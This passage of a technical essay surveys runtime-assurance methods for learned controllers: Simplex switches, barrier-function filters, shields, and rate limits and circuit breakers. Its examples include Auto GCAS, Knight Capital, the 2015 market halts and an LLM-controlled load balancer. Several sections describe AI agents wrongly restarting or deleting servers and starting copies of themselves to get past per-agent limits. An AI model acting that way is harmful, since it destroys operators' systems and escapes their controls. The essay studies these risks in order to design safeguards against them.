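The best field evidence for switching to a fallback comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, where the primary controller is a human pilot. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the US Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

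The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer, and carries out the manoeuvre if the path would enter the buffer. The F-16 version has only this manoeuvre. Engineers could verify it in advance, and pilots recognise it because they learn the same recovery in training.

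*Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, dates the student pilot's rescue to 5 May 2016. The student had passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor, in another jet, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student came round during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

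Timing the recovery was difficult because pilots fly low on purpose. Engineers defined the "time available" as the time left before a pull-up would only just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded that an automatic pull-up with less than 1.5 seconds available would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. The student's aircraft was falling at more than 900 feet per second, so it would fall about 1,350 feet in that time.

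The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, when its nose is too high relative to the airflow, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. Pilots can interrupt the manoeuvre and can choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. It would then prevent no collisions, which is worse than occasionally missing one and losing an aircraft.

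The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's page counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, and the total may have risen since. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the service was still expanding and upgrading the system in spring 2026.

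These numbers are strong evidence that a fallback can prevent a crash when the main controller has failed completely. They don't give a success rate, because neither source reports how many crashes the system failed to prevent or how often it pulled up unnecessarily. The fallback also rarely has to act, with a dozen rescues in a fleet of more than 600 aircraft, because pilots almost always avoid the ground themselves. A learned controller that pushed towards its limits to save energy might need its fallback every day, and then even a small chance of failure per takeover would add up quickly.

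### A standard, and AI pilots

ASTM International's standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft, F3269, is based on the Simplex pattern. Hobbs and colleagues regard it as a near-term route to certification because the developer can concentrate the evidence on the monitor, the switch and the fallback. The standard's second edition also allows for filters that adjust a command instead of replacing the controller.

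F3269 allows several fallbacks side by side, for instance one that avoids the ground, one that avoids other aircraft and one that keeps out of forbidden airspace. These can conflict when two need to act at once. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it takes much more time and money to develop. Separate fallbacks are easier to verify individually, but the switch has to rank them, and an aircraft that pulls up to miss a hill may cross into forbidden airspace.

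In 2023 the US Air Force flew AI pilots in mock dogfights on the X-62A, an F-16 modified to fly under experimental software. Human safety pilots on board could take over from the complex software, reversing the arrangement in Auto GCAS, where simple software backs up a person. Relying on human backup suits a test programme with alert, specially trained crews, but the flights are weaker evidence for how it would work at an installation where the person on call has other things to do.

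### Where the switch stops helping

The induction refers to the plant's true state, but the monitor has only measurements, and a faulty sensor shared with the primary controller will give both wrong data. Auto GCAS checks its inputs to avoid acting on bad data, but the pilot has no protection while those checks prevent it from acting.

Taiwan's F-16s illustrate this dependence. In December 2025 a pilot blacked out and the jet fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before a wingman's calls woke the pilot, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). The jet lacked Auto GCAS, which needs digital flight controls, because Taiwan's older model has analogue ones. Another Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026. In the same report, a former F-16 instructor cautioned against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, which takes its data from the mission computer and could not have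 acted if that computer had failed.

Falling back is easier in a data hall. If the temperature readings become unreliable, the fallback can run every chiller at full capacity, which wastes electricity but doesn't require temperature readings. A fallback that relies on fewer sensors than the primary controller is worth some lost efficiency.

Fallbacks can also become outdated. Sha praises the Boeing 777 for basing its backup control software on the older 747's, which airlines had used for over 25 years. Few fallbacks have such a record. While a learned controller runs a data hall for a year without trouble, the operator may replace pumps and add racks, and nobody will know whether the old cooling rule can still cool the hall. Running the fallback on a schedule, on cool nights when a failure would do little damage, would show whether it still works. If the fallback is a person, these runs would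 also give the staff practice.

Even a well-maintained fallback may be unsuited to the conditions when it takes over. The short cooling rule from the liquid-cooling benchmark lowers the setpoint by 0.9 °C per round when one cabinet is critically hot. If it takes over at 22 °C and the hall needs 18 °C water, it needs five rounds to reach that setpoint. That may be too slow for a hot hall, even if the rule can hold a cool one steady. For the 777, Sha says the primary controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the fallback can handle, so a weaker fallback leaves the primary controller less freedom.

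Simplex is least attractive when the monitor is harder to build than the controller. Checking a sorted list or a stopping distance is trivial. But to check that a self-driving car has overlooked nothing, the monitor has to perceive the road, which is the problem engineers adopted a neural network to solve. Perception Simplex obtains its proof by solving a much smaller problem. Its detector establishes only that something is there, not whether it is a pedestrian or a parked lorry, and gives no guarantee for obstacles that are too low for their distance.

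## Correcting a command instead of replacing the controller

A Simplex switch either accepts a command or rejects it. If a learned controller requests slightly too much acceleration, the fallback brakes as hard as it can, even though slightly less acceleration would have been safe. A **safety filter** instead uses the plant's state and the requested command to find the safe command closest to the request, and sends that on.

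### Clamps and reference governors

A **clamp** keeps a command within fixed bounds, regardless of the state of the plant. A hard clamp with bounds of −1 and 1 changes a command of 1.4 to 1 and leaves 0.5 alone. A smooth clamp, such as the function tanh, approaches the bounds gradually, so it also changes commands that are already within them, such as 0.5, which becomes 0.46. Clamps need little computation and are easy to verify, but they can't prevent a collision. If a clamp limits the vehicle in the wall example to an acceleration of 0.2, the vehicle can still start from rest 8 metres away and hit the wall at about 1.8 metres per second.

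The same problem arises in power grids. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes keeping a learned controller's actions within bounds as straightforward. Keeping the resulting voltages and line flows within their limits is much harder, because the grid responds nonlinearly.

A **reference governor** adjusts the setpoint before a controller receives it. Hobbs and colleagues don't count this as runtime assurance, because nothing checks the controller's own output. A governor therefore suits a controller the engineer already trusts. In the data hall, a device that lowers the learned controller's request from 22 °C to 19 °C is a governor for the chiller's own controller and a filter for the learned one. The device protects the hall because it sits between the untrusted learned controller and the chiller's controller.

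### The barrier condition

Nagumo's condition restricts the plant's motion only on the boundary of the safe set, which is too late for a gradual correction. A filter uses a stronger condition that applies everywhere in the set:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*(*x*),

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far inside the set, *h* is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. A function *h* is a **control barrier function** if, at every state in the safe set, the actuators can carry out at least one command that meets this condition.

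At every step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖² over all *u* in *U*, subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*(*x*),

where *U* is the set of commands that the actuators can carry out. In the usual models the rate of change of *h* depends linearly on the command, which makes this a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. Hobbs and colleagues call the result an **active set invariance filter**.

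For the vehicle, *h* = −2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>² changes at the rate −2*x*<sub>2</sub>(1 + *u*), so the condition becomes

*u* ≤ α*h* / (2*x*<sub>2</sub>) − 1

whenever the vehicle is approaching the wall. The filter sends either this bound or the request, whichever is smaller. At 8 metres from the wall and 3 metres per second, *h* is 7. With α = 1 the bound is 7/6 − 1, so the filter cuts a requested acceleration of 1 to about 0.17. The table compares the filter with a Simplex switch that checks every tenth of a second, for a vehicle 8 metres from the wall whose primary controller requests full acceleration.

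| Speed (m/s) | *h* | Command from the filter | Command from the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.0 | 7 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 3.75 | −0.46 | 1 |
| 3.9 | 0.79 | −0.90 | −1 |
| 4.0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

On the boundary, the switch and the filter both allow only full braking. The filter approaches that limit gradually, which avoids the chattering of a switch, but it starts to intervene earlier. At 3.9 metres per second, the switch would have accepted a request to coast, while the filter changes it to hard braking. A larger α delays the correction and makes it more abrupt. With α = 5, full acceleration passes unchanged up to about 3.6 metres per second at this distance, compared with 2.5 when α = 1.

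The filter depends on its model as much as the switch does. At 8 metres and 3 metres per second, it previously allowed gentle acceleration, but with the earlier tailwind of up to 0.2 it must impose braking of 0.37.

Filters suit systems whose users care about the exact command. The Robotarium, which Hobbs and colleagues describe, is a laboratory where anyone can run code on small wheeled robots over the internet. Its operators can't verify every program, and an experiment is of little use if the robots don't follow the program's commands. A barrier-function filter changes those commands only as much as needed to prevent collisions.

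### Shields for reinforcement learning

Many control decisions are choices from a list, such as which pump to stop, and can't be corrected by making them slightly smaller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) introduced the **shield** for these decisions. The engineer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for specifying what must always or never happen over time. Software then builds the shield from the rules and a simplified model of the plant.

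Suppose a data hall has three pumps, at least two must always run, and a stopped pump must rest for ten minutes before it restarts. If the learned controller stopped one pump four minutes ago, the shield removes "stop a pump" from the controller's options until that pump is running again. A shield can remove unsafe actions before the controller chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. It works during training as well as in service, so the controller can learn by trial and error without its unsafe choices reaching the plant.

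Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that somebody must supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. They argue that this is unavoidable, which seems right, because a device can't block dangerous actions without some information about which ones are dangerous.

### Two tests on learned robot controllers

Su and colleagues found that safe reinforcement learning is rarely used in real power systems, and then mostly in low-risk settings such as building energy management. Research on grids relies on simulators. The clearest recent experiments with filters come from robotics.

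*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) tested real robots that had learned their tasks from demonstrations. Without a filter, the robots were in an unsafe state 56% of the time, and every trial included a violation. With the filter, there were no violations, and the robots completed about 80% of their tasks, roughly as many as without it. Recovering from an intervention usually took a few seconds.

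*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) gave a filter an exact simulator of the robot's surroundings, so its predictions were perfect. Across eight combinations of controller and benchmark, the share of safe episodes rose by between 11.5 and 30.8 percentage points. In one set of 210 paired trials, it rose from 65.7% to 91.4%. The filter made 55 unsafe trials safe and one safe trial unsafe, leaving 18 unsafe. This is encouraging for a robot handling objects on a table, but 18 failures in 210 with a perfect model is too many for an operator who needs a guarantee.

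### When no command satisfies every limit

The optimisation problem may have no solution. Suppose the vehicle must brake at 0.6 or harder to avoid hitting the wall, but at 0.3 or more gently to avoid being hit by a lorry close behind. Each limit is reasonable, but no command meets both.

A poorly chosen barrier can cause the same failure with a single limit. The distance to the wall cannot be used directly as *h*, because its rate of change doesn't depend on the acceleration. A common remedy applies the barrier condition twice, first to the distance and then to the resulting expression. With both constants set to 1, a vehicle 3 metres from the wall at 2.4 metres per second would have to brake at 1.8 metres per second squared, but its brakes can deliver only 1. Full braking would still stop it in 2.88 metres, so the state is recoverable even though no available command satisfies the filter's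 condition.

When no command satisfies every limit, one option is to let the filter violate some of them. The optimisation gets an extra variable for each limit, called slack, that measures how far the command violates it, and a large penalty on slack keeps violations small. A solution then always exists, but it may not be sensible. If the vehicle between the wall and the lorry has equal, heavy penalties on both limits, it brakes at about 0.45, which violates both. The engineer has to decide in advance which limit matters more and weight the penalties accordingly.

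Backup control barrier functions give a stronger guarantee because the optimisation problem always has a solution. They define the safe set implicitly by simulating a fallback controller, whose own command always meets the conditions. This takes more computation. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) notes that for a plant with *n* state variables, the computer must solve *n* + *n*² differential equations at every step. That is 6 equations for the vehicle and 1,640 for a data hall with one temperature for each of 40 racks. The paper adds that certification rules may exclude software that solves a large optimisation problem while the system runs.

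Their alternative mixes the two controllers' commands:

*u* = (1 − μ)*u*<sub>des</sub> + μ*u*<sub>b</sub>.

The filter only has to find the smallest μ between 0 and 1 that meets the barrier conditions, and a formula gives it. For the vehicle at 8 metres and 3 metres per second, a request of 1 and a fallback command of −1 give a μ of about 0.42. In a simulation of the vehicle, this method matched the full optimisation with much less computation. In larger plants, the filter may miss another safe command that is closer to the request, because it considers only mixtures of the request and the fallback.

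Hobbs and colleagues advise having a fallback controller ready in case the optimisation finds no solution. A filter therefore often needs the same verified fallback as a Simplex switch, though it should use the fallback less often.

### Getting stuck behind the filter

A filter changes each command as little as possible and does not plan a route to the goal. If a robot drives straight at a pillar, the nearest safe command is the same direction at a lower speed, and eventually zero. The robot stops in front of the pillar while its controller keeps commanding forward motion. If the robot had approached slightly off-centre, the filter would have left the sideways part of the command unchanged and the robot would have slid past.

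Adding a small sideways component to the requested command can break the deadlock. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) uses this approach for teams of robots. Its tests also illustrate why collision counts alone are a poor measure. In a scene with three robots and four obstacles, robots using a competing method collided in only 4.7% of episodes, but none reached their goals.

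A filter can also push a learned controller into situations absent from its training. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* reports that a barrier-function filter moved the robot away from people and into positions from which its controller could not recover. A filter that instead slowed the robot along its intended path had a 51% higher task success rate in simulation. The equivalent in a data hall would be to change the water temperature more slowly in the direction the controller requested, when that is safe, rather than move it in a different direction.

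### Controllers that rely on the filter

During training, a filter hides the consequences of bad commands. For the vehicle at 8 metres and 3 metres per second, requests of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 all reach the wheels as 0.17. Gadipudi and colleagues used a standard learning algorithm to train simulated robots behind a filter. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes.

Networks trained with a safety layer do not always come to rely on it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 networks with and without different safety layers. In a simulated two-dimensional spacecraft docking task, networks trained behind a Simplex switch succeeded 92% of the time with it and 34% without it. A small penalty for each intervention changed these figures to 73% and 46%. In the three-dimensional version,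 penalised networks did as well without the switch as with it, and networks controlling a simple pendulum showed no reliance. Whether a network became dependent varied with the random starting point of training, so an operator has to test the particular network that will run the plant.

Gadipudi and colleagues tried to train the network to behave like the filter. Their network learns from the corrected commands and from the filter's outputs in artificial near-collision states, which rarely occur in filtered training. This may help explain why Phan and colleagues' pendulum networks failed when they learned from corrections alone. When their input covered only nearby objects, Gadipudi and colleagues' networks had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes without a filter, and they flew up to five small drones. When the input covered the whole scene, the networks collided in up to 8.3% of episodes.

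Their analysis also bounds how much safety margin can be lost to imperfect learning. In a simplified model where the command sets the robot's velocity directly, a network that never violates the barrier condition by more than ν keeps *h* above −ν/α. With α = 1 per second, an error of 5 centimetres per second reduces the margin by at most 5 centimetres, however long the robot runs. The guarantee holds only if the error stays within the assumed limit in every state the robot encounters, and training can make the error small but can't prove that it stays within that limit.

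The opposite approach is to leave the filter on after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained and used behind the same filter eventually performs as well as one trained with the limits in mind, provided the filter prevents every violation and never intervenes unnecessarily. Leaving the filter on is the better choice for infrastructure, because the operator rarely has a good reason to remove it. Gadipudi and colleagues had a good reason, because their joint filter for 20 robots took 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available.

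A permanent filter can still fail, so the operator should know how often it changes the controller's commands. In one pendulum test in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the safety layer intervened on 80.6% of steps, and the system behaved like an ordinary linear controller. If a data hall's filter intervenes that often, the operator is paying for a neural network that contributes little, and a filter failure would leave the hall with a controller whose commands have rarely been carried out unchanged.

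### Learned filters

For complicated plants, researchers increasingly use learned filters. *FAITH* (2026) uses recorded experience to train the filter, the fallback controller and the network that scores how safe an action is. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches for the nearest action that a learned scoring network accepts, and uses a learned fallback if it finds none. The filter in *AnySafe* (2025) uses a learned representation of the scene and thresholds calibrated from data. It performed about as well as filters that received the true state.

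Learned filters have the same weakness as learned safe sets, because what counts as safe depends on an unverified network. If the filter and the controller were both trained on data from a mild winter, they may both make errors during a heatwave.

Where a good simulator exists, the monitor in the Black-Box Simplex design can check a learned filter's proposed commands before they reach the plant. Without a good simulator, a learned filter can still reduce the number of dangerous commands, but engineers should design the trips and other outer layers as if the filter were not there.

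## Rate limits and circuit breakers

Simplex switches and safety filters predict what a command will do, so they need a model of the plant. Nobody has a good model of a large cloud service or a stock market. An engineer can still limit how much a controller changes in these systems, because that only requires counting the changes.

A **rate limit** caps how much may change per unit of time, such as 1% of a company's servers restarted every ten minutes. A **quota** caps the total, such as 50 restarts for an entire maintenance job. A quota that renews every day is a slow rate limit. A **circuit breaker** stops an activity when a measured value crosses a threshold and lets it resume only under a stated condition. For example, if three servers fail to come back, it might block all restarts until an engineer has examined those servers.

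These limits give people time to notice a fault, but they don't improve the controller's decisions. If the limit allows a rate *r*, and people need a time *T* to detect the fault and respond, the fault can change at most *r* × *T*. An operator who can tolerate losing 10% of the servers and needs an hour to respond should therefore allow no more than 10% an hour. Enforcing the limit requires no model, but choosing it requires a realistic estimate of *T*.

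### Three devices with one name

An electrical circuit breaker disconnects a circuit when the current gets high enough to overheat the wiring, and a person usually closes it again after finding the fault. In power grids, separate protective relays trigger the large breakers.

The software circuit breaker is a pattern for programs that depend on other programs. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising the pattern. When a service stops responding, the programs waiting for it can run out of resources and fail too. The breaker counts failed calls and, after too many, rejects new ones immediately. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, the breaker then enters a "half-open" state that allows trial calls. It closes and resumes normal calls after a set number of consecutive successes, but opens again if a trial call fails.

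A circuit breaker protects callers from a failing service and gives the service a chance to recover. It does little to stop a faulty caller. If an agent deletes healthy servers and the control plane carries out every deletion without an error, the breaker records only successes and stays closed.

In financial markets, a circuit breaker halts trading in a security after a large price move. It stops everyone from trading, including people who think the price is wrong and want to correct it.

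### Counting restarts across a fleet

Suppose a company has 2,000 servers, and a faulty agent restarts healthy ones that then fail to come back. A limit of 1% per ten minutes allows 20 restarts in each period. If detection and response take an hour, the company loses 120 servers, or 6%. The loss can reach 7% if the limit resets at fixed times, because an agent that starts just before a reset can use seven periods' allowances within the hour.

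Now suppose the company runs twenty agents, each with its own limit of 1%. Together they can restart 400 servers every ten minutes and the whole fleet in 50 minutes, before the response arrives and without any agent exceeding its limit. Twenty agents built on the same language model might well do this if they all received the same misleading alert.

The engineer should therefore attach the limit to the plant rather than to each agent. The control plane can keep a single count of every restart, whoever orders it. The twenty agents then share 20 restarts per ten minutes, and the hour's loss is 6% again. The limit also holds if someone adds more agents or an agent starts copies of itself. One faulty agent could use up the shared allowance and block the others, so smaller limits on each agent are still useful.

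### Knight Capital's missing limits

Knight Capital was a US broker whose trading made up about a tenth of the volume in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, the program that sends orders to exchanges, malfunctioned for about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault began when a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once activated an old function, and that function was still on the eighth server. The old function no longer kept count of the shares it had bought or sold, so it kept sending orders.

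The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and over 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares short. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have limits that would have helped. A broker's controls had to block orders that would exceed preset limits on total credit or capital, which amounts to a quota. They also had to block apparent duplicates and erroneous orders that exceeded price or size limits, individually or over a short period.

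Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached the router, where the fault was. A cap on each order's price didn't apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Even where it did apply, it would have let through any number of unwanted orders at ordinary prices. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a check that doesn't require a theory of how share prices move.

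Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. It relied on people to monitor the account on a screen that did not display the limits. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million could have acted within about a second. At that average rate, a person who noticed the problem after five minutes would have found positions of roughly $740 million.

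The staff responded by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse because the old function then started sending orders from those servers as well.

### Over a thousand halts in one morning

Unlike Knight, the US stock market had an automatic stop on 24 August 2015, and it triggered repeatedly. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) describes how it works. Each security may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If quotes remain at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the security's main exchange declares a five-minute pause that applies to every market. Trading then reopens with an auction.

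Prices fell sharply when the market opened on Aug. 24. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the SEC's count of 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can't do this properly while the fund is halted or many of the shares in its basket have yet to start trading.

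The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) reports that in a sample of 462 funds, trading paused more than four times in 50 funds and 11 times in one. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened most in the funds that paused. Between two pauses, the gap in one fund that tracks the S&P 500 reached more than 250 times its average. In two other funds that track the same index, it was about six times wider than usual.

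The halts may not have caused the bad prices, since a fund in trouble would have both more halts and wider gaps. The analysis was exploratory and did not separate these two explanations. Moise and Flaherty's study of earlier halts found that prices tended to return afterwards to the band from before the halt, which suggests that many halts interrupted temporary shortages of buyers or sellers, as intended. But the repeated halts are good evidence that the procedure for resuming trading was poor.

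The exchanges changed that procedure. Previously, other markets could resume trading ten minutes after a pause began, even if the main exchange had not yet set a reopening price. An SEC order in the Federal Register (2017) required them to wait for that price, unless a technical fault prevented the main exchange from reopening, and prohibited any market from resuming without a new price band. The exchanges expected this to reduce repeat pauses. A breaker that resets after a fixed time may trip again, because nobody has established that the problem is over.

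A separate breaker for the whole market, which would have stopped trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index had fallen by 7%, did not trip. The SEC staff summary reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* puts the index's fall at 5.2%. The breaker's threshold was sensible, but the index was out of date because it used shares' closing prices from the previous Friday until they opened on the New York Stock Exchange. At current prices, the holdings of the largest fund tracking the index had fallen by 8%.

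### Language models that steer web traffic

Few experiments have put language models behind this kind of limit and reported how often the limit took effect. Chauhan and Pendyala (2026) did so in *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy*, using HAProxy, load-balancing software that distributes web requests among servers. They tested 15 small open-weight models in 224 ten-minute runs with three to nine servers. In each run, roughly a third of the servers returned errors on 5% of requests. Every ten seconds, the model received the error rates and could change a server's share of traffic, drain the server so that it received no new sessions, or return it to service.

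Fixed rules limited every plan to three actions and one drained server per cycle. A server's traffic weight, which ran from 1 to 100, could change by at most 50 points. The rules dropped excess actions and reduced larger weight changes to 50 points.

At least one rule acted on 194 of 11,889 decision steps (1.63%). The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, triggered rules most often, on 5.2% of its steps. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model followed at 4.0%, and the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 at 3.3%. Three models never triggered a rule. Two of them were among the best at finding the faulty servers, but the third was so weak that it never drained one, so an operator can't treat a lack of triggers as evidence of a good controller.

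The one-drain rule took effect on 62 steps, when a model tried to drain two or three servers at once. Chauhan and Pendyala argue that it prevented the kind of overreaction that caused the worst results. Their data don't establish this, because every run had the rules switched on. The worst result, in which users received nearly eight times as many errors as with no controller, came from a run with three servers, and the one-drain rule never took effect in runs of that size. In the larger fleets, two or three servers were faulty, so some of the blocked plans may have been correct. Blocking them did little harm, since a model that wanted to drain three servers had to wait only about 20 seconds longer for the last one.

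The rule also lets a controller empty a nine-server fleet in 90 seconds, at one drain per ten-second cycle, and Chauhan and Pendyala describe no cap on the total number drained. Even the useful drains slowed some requests, because the remaining servers had to handle all the traffic. With the larger models in control, the slowest 5% of requests took at least 40 milliseconds, compared with about 16 without a controller. The one-drain rule only slows the loss of capacity. A minimum number of servers in service, such as six out of nine, would directly protect the capacity that users need.

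### Slow harm and single large actions

A controller can do great damage without exceeding a rate limit. At 1% per ten minutes, an agent can restart every server in 16 hours and 40 minutes. A second limit over a longer period, such as 5% a day, would extend that to 20 days. But if nobody notices the fault, neither *T* nor the harm has an upper bound. An agent that disabled the backups on one server a day would stay within almost any practical limit, and the operator might find out only when a disk failed.

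A limit on changes per cycle can't detect some harmful behaviour, such as a model repeatedly reversing its own actions. In 80.4% of Chauhan and Pendyala's runs, the model switched at least one server back and forth between drained and active. In 149 runs, the model had at some point drained exactly the faulty servers, but 83 of those runs ended with a different set drained. A minimum dwell time, like the one that stops a Simplex switch from chattering, would reduce this switching.

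Limiting the number of commands also fails when one command can do all the damage. Deleting a test server and deleting the main customer database each count as one deletion. AI agents have already been involved in deletion incidents. The engineer can instead limit the number of customers or the amount of data affected, but then someone has to model what each command would affect, and the limit was supposed to make such modeling unnecessary. It is often simpler to delay the deletion. If the control plane hides a deleted database for three days before erasing it, the operator has three days to notice, however large the database is.

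### When the limit blocks the repair

A rate limit that slows a fault also slows the recovery from it. Under the 1% limit, an urgent security update that requires restarting all 2,000 servers would take almost 17 hours. In the data hall, if the water temperature can change by only 0.5 °C every ten minutes, an emergency drop from 22 °C to 18 °C would take 80 minutes, and the servers may overheat before then.

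The engineer can limit water temperature changes in the dangerous direction only, so that the controller may warm the water slowly but cool it as fast as the chiller allows. Restarts have no safe direction, because a restart can cause a fault or fix one. The operator therefore needs a way to override the restart limit, using credentials that the agent doesn't hold. The override should apply to one named job and expire afterwards.

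The override should raise the limit without removing it, because people make mistakes in emergencies too. If Knight's staff had removed the new code from one server and checked its outgoing orders before touching the next, they might have discovered their mistake with six good servers left. The security update could go to 1% of the fleet first, then 10%, then the rest, with a ten-minute check after each of the first two stages. The checks would add 20 minutes, and a bad update would reach only 20 servers if the first check caught it.

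## Flight envelope protection and what happens when it is lost

Aircraft makers know far more about how their aircraft will behave than cloud operators know about their services. They can calculate and test when a wing will stall and how much load it can bear, so they can write software that limits a pilot's commands based on how the aircraft is flying at that moment. Engineers call this **flight envelope protection**. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner to have it in full. Accident investigators have since examined several flights on which such software disengaged, acted on false data or was itself at fault, and much of what they found applies to any safety layer that relies on sensors.

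### The flight envelope

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far to move each control surface on the wings and tail. The rules for this calculation are the aircraft's **control laws**.

The flight envelope is the range of conditions in which the aircraft stays controllable and in one piece. Four quantities describe most of it:

- **Angle of attack** is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift up to a critical value, beyond which the airflow separates from the wing and the lift drops. The wing has then stalled.
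- **Load factor** is lift divided by weight. It is 1 in steady level flight, and airliners are typically built for a limit of 2.5.
- **Speed** has an upper limit because air loads grow with it.
- **Bank** is the sideways tilt of the wings in a turn.

These limits depend on one another. A level turn at bank angle φ needs a load factor of 1/cos φ, so at 60 degrees the wings must carry twice the aircraft's weight. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the stall speed grows with the square root of the load factor. An aircraft that stalls at 130 knots in level flight stalls at about 184 knots in that turn. A fixed minimum speed would therefore be too low for the turn or needlessly high for level flight. The critical angle of attack varies much less, which makes it the better quantity to limit.

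### Normal, alternate and direct law

The Airbus A330 usually flies under a control law called normal law and switches to a simpler one when its computers detect certain faults, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority.

| Law | Stick forward or back commands | Stick left or right commands | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|
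| Normal | load factor | rate of roll | angle of attack, load factor, high speed, pitch and bank |
| Alternate 1 | load factor | rate of roll | load factor and bank; a stall warning replaces the angle-of-attack limit |
| Alternate 2 | load factor | control surfaces directly | load factor; stall warning |
| Direct | control surfaces directly | control surfaces directly | none; stall warning |

Normal law works like a safety filter. A pilot who holds the stick fully back gets the largest angle of attack the software allows, which is below the stalling angle. The bank limit is 67 degrees, at which a level turn needs a load factor of about 2.5. The angle-of-attack limit guarantees only that the aircraft will not stall. BEA notes that if the engines give too little thrust for level flight at the maximum angle, the aircraft will descend without stalling.

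A fault in one elevator, the surface that pitches the aircraft up or down, can lead to alternate law 1. Losing two of the three air data units leads to alternate law 2, and losing all the primary flight control computers leads to direct law. In each case the pilot keeps control but loses some of the protection.

The computers also have to detect bad data. For airspeed, they use the middle value of three readings. If the readings are 272, 270 and 97 knots, they use 270, then reject the 97 and average the other two. If the remaining two also disagree too much, the computers reject both and switch to alternate 2.

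Voting cannot detect three sensors that fail together and agree, so the A330's computers also switch to alternate 2 if the voted airspeed falls by more than 30 knots in one second. Slowing down that fast would take a braking force of about one and a half times the aircraft's weight, so the reading is almost certainly wrong.

### Hard limits and soft limits

In normal law, Airbus uses hard limits that no amount of force on the stick can override. Boeing chose soft limits for its 777. The controls become heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, and a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past it.

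The argument for hard limits is that they let pilots use all of the aircraft's performance. Few airline pilots have flown at 2.5 g, so a pilot who had to avoid another aircraft would probably approach that limit cautiously and might turn too gently. With a hard limit, the pilot can immediately move the stick all the way. Hard limits also guard against a pilot who overreacts. In 2001, a pilot's rudder movements broke the tail fin off an American Airlines A300, an older design without this kind of protection.

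Boeing's approach makes sense if the software may be wrong, or if breaking a limit may be the lesser danger. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 fell into a steep dive over the Pacific after an engine lost power. The crew recovered by pulling an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice the design limit. The pull damaged the tail but saved everyone on board, and a hard limit would have prevented it. Airbus replied that its protection would have kept the aircraft out of the dive. Both claims are plausible, and the choice depends on whether pilots or protection software make serious mistakes more often.

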